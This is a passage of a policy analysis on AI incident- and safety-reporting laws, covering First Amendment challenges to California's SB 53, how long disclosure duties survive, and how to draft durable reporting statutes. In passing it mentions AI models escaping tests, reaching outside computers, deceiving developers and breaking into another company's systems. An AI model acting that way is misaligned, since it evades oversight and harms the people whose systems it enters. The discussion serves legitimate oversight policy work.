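Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also undermine the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The ruling could be narrower, because xAI's First Amendment claim challenges the law only as applied to xAI. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that the company's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". But even a ruling for California could make later suits easier if the judges require intermediate scrutiny, because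 the state would then have to produce evidence for each new duty. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* supports giving governments more leeway than intermediate scrutiny allows. The institute's support for a compelled disclosure is somewhat more persuasive because it exists to defend free speech.

### How the frontier AI laws might fare

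No court has applied the climate ruling to SB 53, and nobody appears to have challenged SB 53 on free-speech grounds, so any forecast relies on analogy. Such a forecast also applies mostly to California, because Ninth Circuit rulings don't bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois. If the analogy holds, a disclosure requirement is most likely to survive a free-speech challenge when it covers past facts about a company's own systems.

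**Incident reports** fit that description best. A developer that reports when its model escaped from a test, and which computers it reached, is much like a factory that reports its own emissions. California's definition of an incident is the weak point, because before reporting that a model deceived it, a company has to judge whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Its lawyers could argue that this forces the company to state an opinion.

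**Test results** should also be fairly safe in court if the company has already run the test. A model's score on a test of biological weapons knowledge is a fact about a product, and customers and investors might well care about it. But the risk summaries SB 53 requires contain conclusions as well as scores. A judge could let the state require companies to publish the scores but not the conclusions.

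**Published safety frameworks** are harder to classify. Much of a framework is a factual account of the company's tests and safeguards, but it must also explain the thresholds at which the company thinks a model could cause a catastrophe. The company's lawyers would compare this with AB 587, which made social media companies explain what they considered extremism. California could reply that a safety threshold is closer to an engineering specification than a political opinion. If the state lost, it could no longer require frameworks, though it could still use consumer law against a company that published one voluntarily and lied in it.

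**Forecasts of catastrophic risk** are the most exposed to legal challenge because they resemble the climate-risk reports that the judges rejected. The summaries of internal risks that California receives involve predictions about events that have never happened, and experts disagree about how likely those events are. An opponent could easily call the summaries speculative and contested.

**Keeping filings confidential** gives a reporting law only limited protection in court. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children, even though the state would have kept the assessments private. Confidentiality may even hurt the state's case. The judges in the climate case relied on investors' use of emissions figures when buying shares, but no investor or customer will read a confidential report to the Office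 of Emergency Services. California would have to argue that an incident report is an ordinary part of safety regulation, like a carmaker's crash report, and does not have to be connected to a sale.

Courts may be more willing to uphold required forecasts than this reading suggests. Even under strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths is about as compelling an interest as a state can have. The judges thought California could estimate supply-chain emissions itself, but no outsider can estimate what an unreleased model has been doing inside a company's network, and voluntary reporting has been patchy. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is also a technical question, even when experts disagree about the answer. Governments already require drug makers and nuclear operators to predict what might go wrong. Treating every compelled risk assessment as ideology would endanger those rules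 too, so judges have a reason to distinguish safety forecasts from reports on climate strategy.

The ruling could also leave developers with less to gain from fighting disclosure. SB 53 was easier for them to accept than the vetoed SB 1047, which would also have regulated their conduct. But the judges in the climate case regarded direct regulation as less of a burden on speech than a compelled report. If a court struck down the reporting duties on that reasoning, California's legislators could return to regulating conduct, which is easier to defend under the First Amendment but which most developers like much less.

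If a court struck down one of SB 53's duties, the rest of the law would probably survive. California courts generally keep the rest of a law if it works without the invalid part and the legislature would have passed it anyway. The state could collect incident reports without requiring a safety framework, and the whistleblower rules don't depend on either. But if companies no longer had to publish a framework, the fines for breaking one would have little left to apply to. Developers that sell in Europe would still have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, because the First Amendment is no defence against EU law.

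## Which design features make a disclosure duty last?

The drafters of a reporting law can decide who may grant exemptions, when the first reports are due and who keeps copies, but they can't choose the next president or the judges who will hear a challenge to the law. Political scientists have measured how long American laws and programmes last, which gives a rough idea of the risk of rollback. Hardly any of that research is about disclosure, so most of the evidence on design has to come from case studies.

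### How long laws and programmes survive

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell examined the 2,059 federal programmes set up between 1971 and 2003 and found high rates of cuts, alterations and closures, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) reports that a programme had about a 1% chance of ending in any one year during its first ten years, and that the risk slowly fell after that. Eric Patashnik, who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that the yearly chance of ending or changing substantially was 4% to 5%. Programmes were more likely to end when the party balance in Congress moved away from what it had been when they were created.

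Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead searched old newspapers and reference books for major laws that Congress had repealed, and found 89 repeals between 1877 and 2012 (*Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* describes the data). They used survival analysis to estimate how a law's risk of repeal changes over time. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), their main result is that repeal is most likely when a united party wins control after a long time in the minority. For the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995, an increase of one standard deviation in party unity roughly tripled the predicted chance of repeal. A law's risk of repeal rose for about ten years and then fell. Patashnik adds that laws with votes from both parties were less likely to be repealed than laws that one party passed alone, even when the total vote was the same.

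*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) found that Congress was more likely to amend laws written by diverse coalitions, such as those passed when different parties held Congress and the White House. This seems to conflict with the finding about repeal, but both could be true. A united party may write a coherent law that needs few repairs, and still leave the losing party angry enough to repeal it later. An amendment can also strengthen a law rather than weaken it.

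Passing a law has very long-lasting effects. *How long do policy changes matter* compares policies that narrowly passed or narrowly failed in American state referendums since 1900. A century later, just under 80% of those that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. So a disclosure duty that fails once can still become law later, but it is much less likely to be in force in the long run than one that passes.

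The closest evidence on reporting is *Report Stalemate* (Dionne 2016), a conference paper on 319 reports that federal agencies had to send to Congress or other bodies. The agencies themselves had listed these reports as outdated or duplicative. The State Department, for example, had been required to report on Cyprus every two months since 1978, although the White House budget office said the reports had contained nothing new for years. Repeal was more than 90% less likely when the president faced an opposition Congress. Dionne argues that the two sides didn't think such small matters were worth bargaining over. This stalemate also stopped an opposition Congress from strengthening the reports.

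In Dionne's fullest model, reports with no fixed schedule were about 85% less likely to be repealed than regular ones. The same may hold for AI incident reports, which are due only after an incident. But the schedule was a secondary variable in the study, and Dionne offers no theory of why it mattered.

Dionne's data include only reports that had lasted until 2010 and that agencies wanted to drop, so they can't show why a valued report lasts. They also concern government agencies, which have less money at stake than companies do. If the pattern still holds for companies, Congress will do little to repeal or improve federal reporting duties when the president's opponents control it. But the Treasury and the SEC didn't need a vote of Congress for what they did in 2025.

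The repeal research has the same limitation. LegBranch notes that courts, sunset clauses and defunding can also undo a statute, but the data count only repeals. By that measure, the Corporate Transparency Act has survived, even though it no longer applies to 99.9% of the businesses it once covered.

Patashnik's account of why some laws last is more useful to a drafter than the averages. He argues that a law is more likely to last if it gives an organised group something to defend, if companies make investments that depend on it, and if it weakens the institutions its opponents rely on. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, for example, it also arranged to close the board that had shielded them from competition. Laws whose benefits are spread thinly seldom lead the public to organise, but they can create an organised group among firms that provide a service under the law. The auditors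 that Illinois will require AI developers to hire from 2028 could become such a group.

### Nineteen duties compared

The table covers the main reporting duties whose fate is at least partly known. "Backup" means that another government required similar reports. "Benefit" means that a company or agency gained something specific by reporting. The state AI laws are too new to include.

| Duty | Legal footing | Who could undo it | Organised users | Benefit | Backup | Content | Outcome |
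|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union finances | Statute | Congress | No | No | No | Facts | Lasted; expanded in 2003 |
| Mortgage lending | Statute | Congress | Yes | No | No | Facts | Expanded in 1989 |
| Toxic releases | Statute | Congress; EPA could narrow it | Yes | No | No | Facts | Cut in 2006, restored in 2009 |
| Workforce by race and sex | Rule | EEOC | Few | No | No | Facts | Repeal proposed |
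| Greenhouse gases | Rule | EPA | Yes | For some | Some states | Facts | Postponed; repeal proposed |
| Oil and mining payments | Statute, needing a rule | Congress; SEC could narrow it | Yes | No | EU, Canada | Facts | Returned in weaker form |
| Company ownership | Statute, with open exemption | Treasury | Yes | No | No | Facts | Almost all companies exempt |
| SEC climate rule | Rule | SEC | Yes | No | California, EU | Mixed | Never took effect; repeal proposed |
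| EU sustainability | Directive | EU legislature | Some | No | No | Mixed | Cut by about 90% |
| All-agency strike summary | Executive order | President | Some | No | No | Facts | Revoked in 2019 |
| All-agency strike report | Statute, with sunset | Congress, by doing nothing | Some | No | No | Facts | Expired in 2022 |
| Pentagon casualties | Statute | Congress | Some | No | No | Facts | Survives with less detail |
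| Surveillance statistics | Statute | Congress | Yes | Helps renew powers | No | Facts | Survives |
| Cyberattacks | Statute, needing a rule | CISA, by delay | Few | Legal protection | No | Facts | Rule missed its deadline |
| AI developers | Executive order | President | No | No | No | Plans, tests | Revoked in 2025 |
| Automated-vehicle crashes | Agency order | NHTSA | Yes | No | Some states | Facts | Kept, with lighter terms |
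| Government AI uses | Order, then statute | Congress | Some | No | No | Facts | Survives; expires in 2028 |
| California: own emissions | Statute | Legislature, courts | Yes | No | EU, for some | Facts | Survives so far |
| California: climate risks | Statute | Legislature, courts | Yes | No | EU, for some | Forecasts | On hold; probably unconstitutional |

A duty's legal basis makes the clearest difference. Six of the American federal duties rested on an executive order or an agency's discretion. Officials revoked two, have proposed to end three, and kept only the crash reports. Of the ten that rested on a federal statute, seven still work, though some in reduced form.

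A drafter can learn most from the other three reports, which covered company ownership, CIA strikes and cyberattacks. Congress never voted to end them. The company ownership statute let the Treasury exempt almost everyone, the CIA strikes statute had an expiry date, and the cyberattack statute had no effect until an agency finished a rule. A statute protects a report well only if no one outside Congress can stop the reporting.

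Organised users have been better at reversing rollbacks than at preventing them. Greenhouse gas, ownership and payment reports all had active defenders when officials or Congress cut them, which does not fit well with Fung and colleagues' theory. But users helped restore the toxic release figures within about two years, and Oxfam sued the SEC twice to get the payments rule written. Union reporting also fits the theory poorly, but for the opposite reason, since it lasted for decades with almost no users.

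Very few of the duties benefited those who had to report, so these cases are weak evidence about whether such a benefit makes a duty last. The surveillance statistics lasted while the agencies needed Congress to renew their powers. The carbon storage credit gave some companies a reason to defend greenhouse gas reporting until the Treasury let them use an engineer's certificate instead of the report. Such a benefit protects a report only while the report is the only way to get it. The 2015 law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed even though those companies liked it.

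Backup reports required by other governments did not save any of the duties they duplicated, but they kept information coming. European oil companies went on publishing their payments to governments while the SEC spent years rewriting its rule. However, governments often retreat together. The EU cut back its sustainability reporting requirements in the same period that the SEC gave up its climate rule. A backup can also depend on the program it duplicates, as several states rely on EPA's methods for their own greenhouse gas figures.

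The two California laws are the only test of whether a duty to disclose facts is safer than a duty to disclose forecasts, and the judges did treat facts and forecasts differently. Outside court, limiting a duty to facts has not protected it. The duty to report the names and addresses of a company's owners was rolled back, even though that information is about as factual as a report can be.

These nineteen cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. They became well known largely because people fought over them, so the table leaves out dull reports that have continued for decades or quietly stopped. The features also overlap. For example, reports on secret operations tend to have both a weak legal basis and powerful opponents. One administration revoked, suspended, narrowed or proposed to end six of these duties in 2025 and 2026, so those six are closer to one test of how a determined government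 behaves than to six separate tests of design.

### The chance of lasting eight years

Estimating how much a second or third jurisdiction might help starts with how likely a disclosure duty is to last in one. If a duty to report AI incidents has a 10% chance of repeal each year, its chance of lasting eight years, or two presidential terms, is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The 10% is an assumption, and it is ten times the rate at which young federal programmes end. At 1% a year, the chance of lasting eight years would be about 92%. A repeal rate above 1% seems reasonable for a contested subject, particularly if "repeal" includes exemptions and suspensions.

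Suppose California, New York and the EU each have such a duty, with the same yearly risk, and what happens to one has no effect on the others. The probability that all three disappear within eight years is (1 − 0.43)³, or about 0.18, so the probability that at least one survives is 0.82. If there is also a 30% chance that Congress pre-empts the two state laws, leaving only the EU's, the probability that at least one survives falls to 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.43, or about 0.70.

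The assumption that the three duties are independent is weak. The same companies lobby in all three places, New York copied much of California's law, and a single accident or recession could change opinion everywhere. If half of each duty's 10% yearly risk came from events that would end all three at once, the chance that at least one survives would fall to about 0.63.

| Assumption | Chance that at least one duty lasts eight years |
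|---|---|
| One jurisdiction | 0.43 |
| Three, independent | 0.82 |
| Three, with a 30% chance that pre-emption removes two | 0.70 |
| Three, with half the risk shared and no pre-emption | 0.63 |
| Three that always fall together | 0.43 |

Copying a disclosure law into more states helps less than it appears to. A jurisdiction with different courts, political parties and companies adds more protection than another similar state. This makes EU disclosure rules valuable to American readers, although the public sees little of what companies file there.

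The calculation also assumes the risk is the same every year, but much of it comes with a change of government. Two changes of government, each with a 34% chance of ending the duty, would give the same 0.43. More importantly, the calculation treats survival as yes or no. If California repealed its law and the EU kept a duty that covered only deaths, that would still count as success in the table.

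### What to write into an AI reporting law

The statute itself should specify who must report, by what date, and the minimum a report must contain. An agency can safely choose the form and the technical details. To avoid a wait like the one for cyberattack reports, the statute can include a short standard form that applies from a fixed date unless the agency has issued a better one.

The drawback is that legislators' mistakes are hard to fix once they are in a statute. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018) argues that political polarisation has made important American statutes even less likely to be amended. California wrote its definition of a critical safety incident into SB 53, and that definition did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

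**Exemptions** need a limit that an official who opposes disclosure can't loosen. A percentage cap might have saved the ownership reports, but it would work badly for frontier AI, where so few companies report that exempting one could remove the most important filings. A legislature could instead forbid exemptions for large frontier developers and make any other exemption expire after two years. The regulator would then be less able to help a company with a real problem, such as a required detail that turned out to reveal a security flaw. Letting the regulator suspend one required item for a few months would deal with most such cases.

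Publication should not depend on an official's permission. A developer could send its full incident report to the regulator and, on the same day, post a short notice with the date, the model, the type of incident and whether it affected anyone outside the company. A later government could stop new notices, but it couldn't take back copies people had already made. Developers could also file a statement for any quarter in which they had nothing to report, like the monthly one that NHTSA dropped. The statement should say what they had checked, because Anthropic found its incidents only by reviewing old test runs.

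Even a short notice could alert attackers to an unfixed flaw, so the law would have to allow some delay. Publicity also gives a company a reason to decide that a borderline event wasn't an incident. Confidential filing avoids both problems, but then outsiders can't see when the reports stop.

**Copies** are an inexpensive way to protect reports that are already public. Companies keep system cards on their own websites, where they can edit or remove them, but a library or university could save each version on the day of release. Confidential reports are harder to protect this way. Sharing them with other states would guard against the kind of deletion FinCEN has planned, but every extra copy could be stolen, and some of these reports will describe how to get past a developer's defences. A reasonable compromise is to share the full reports with one or two other regulators and ban their destruction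 for a set number of years.

**Funding** from fees, as in New York, protects the office from budget cuts. Without such protection, an office can lose its staff even if its duty remains, as when the Pentagon was still required to report casualties but lost the staff who investigated the deaths. But only a handful of companies will pay New York's fees, so the office will depend on the firms it supervises and would lose money if one of them dropped below the threshold. The legislature could cover such a loss by guaranteeing a minimum budget from general taxes, though a later legislature could cut that too.

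**A legal benefit** for reporting could give developers a reason to defend the duty. For example, a state could reduce the penalty for an incident if the developer reported it fully and on time, and bar regulators from using the report itself as evidence. But people harmed by the incident would be worse off if they also lost evidence they could have used in court. Companies might also file vague reports to get the protection. The law should therefore protect only complete reports and should not restrict private claims.

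**Timing** matters because companies pay for a report before anyone can use it. In 1988, Congress passed a law on catastrophic health costs by a large majority, then repealed it about a year later after opponents falsely told all older people that they would owe the highest premium. Patashnik and Zelizer use the case to show how misleading claims can stop a law from becoming established. An AI reporting office could reduce this danger by publishing something useful in its first year, even though its data will be at their worst then. The SEC's climate rule had produced no such results when opponents attacked it.

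Companies' expectation that a disclosure duty will be repealed can also make repeal more likely. According to a summary of Forrest Maltzman's research in Grantome, a database of research grants, people who expect a law to be repealed or revised won't invest in complying with it. Companies that haven't spent anything on compliance lose nothing when the duty ends, whereas those that have already built systems to detect incidents may prefer that their rivals have to do the same.

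**The choice of bill** involves a harder trade-off. Biden's AI reports disappeared along with an order that opponents disliked for other reasons. A separate law looks safer but is harder to pass, and several of the duties that lasted, including the Pentagon's casualty report, began as clauses in a defence bill that both parties wanted. A reporting duty is therefore better placed in a popular bill than in a divisive one.

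Lawmakers face similar choices outside disclosure. Scheffler (2024) describes "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs" in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health law. Congress and the courts have since removed or cut back several of its major provisions. *Will Tax Reform Be Stable?* finds that politically extreme tax policies are more likely to be reversed than moderate ones. That favours modest duties for AI reporting, but California's law did not cover the break-in because its definition was narrow.

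### Durability against revision

A reporting duty can outlast its usefulness, as the Cyprus reports did. The risk is greater with AI because a form written in 2026 may cover tests that nobody runs by 2029. The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which makes legislators review the duty and ends obsolete ones that nobody would bother to repeal.

The evidence is weak for supporters' further claim that a sunset makes a law easier to pass. Underhill and Ayres (2022) asked 1,639 American adults about proposed laws on drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Some of the laws had no sunset, some had an ordinary one, and some would expire or continue depending on an evaluation. Sunsets raised support for laws with a conservative slant, but not overall. Legislators may react differently from the public, and none of these laws concerned AI or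 disclosure.

Patashnik advises putting short time limits on programmes whose beneficiaries will fight to renew them, such as dental care for older people, and making other programmes as permanent as possible. Any of those other programmes that must expire should have at least ten years to build support. AI incident reporting belongs in this second group, because the people it might save from a future accident don't know who they are and so won't fight to renew it. With a short time limit, it could expire as the report on CIA strikes did.

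It makes more sense to let the details expire than the duty itself. A statute could require the regulator to renew its list of reportable incidents and its computing threshold every three years. If the regulator missed the deadline, a broader definition in the statute would apply, covering, for example, every case in which a model entered an outside system without permission. Delay usually suits developers, but those who disliked the broader definition would want the regulator to finish on time. A missed deadline could, however, flood the regulator with minor reports. The regulator could also meet the deadline with a very narrow list, so the statute would still need to set a minimum for what the list covers.

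Rules for incident reports need less revision than rules for capability disclosures. A model breaking into another company's computers will be just as easy to describe in ten years, so a legislature can write most of that duty into law now. Tests for dangerous abilities go out of date quickly, so the statute should require developers to publish their test results by the day of release and let an expert body decide which tests are required. Until that body acts, developers could choose easy tests. That is a weakness, but a smaller one than requiring obsolete tests by law.

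Frequent changes can even make a law more secure. Under the Social Security Act of 1935, the government began collecting taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay regular pensions until 1942, and the programme was losing popularity to a rival scheme that paid at once. In 1939 Congress brought the first payments forward to 1940 and made them more generous, and in 1950 it improved the programme again. Patashnik and Zelizer credit these amendments with helping the programme build lasting support. California's yearly review of SB 53 could help AI reporting in a similar way if the legislature extended the review to cover the definition of an incident.
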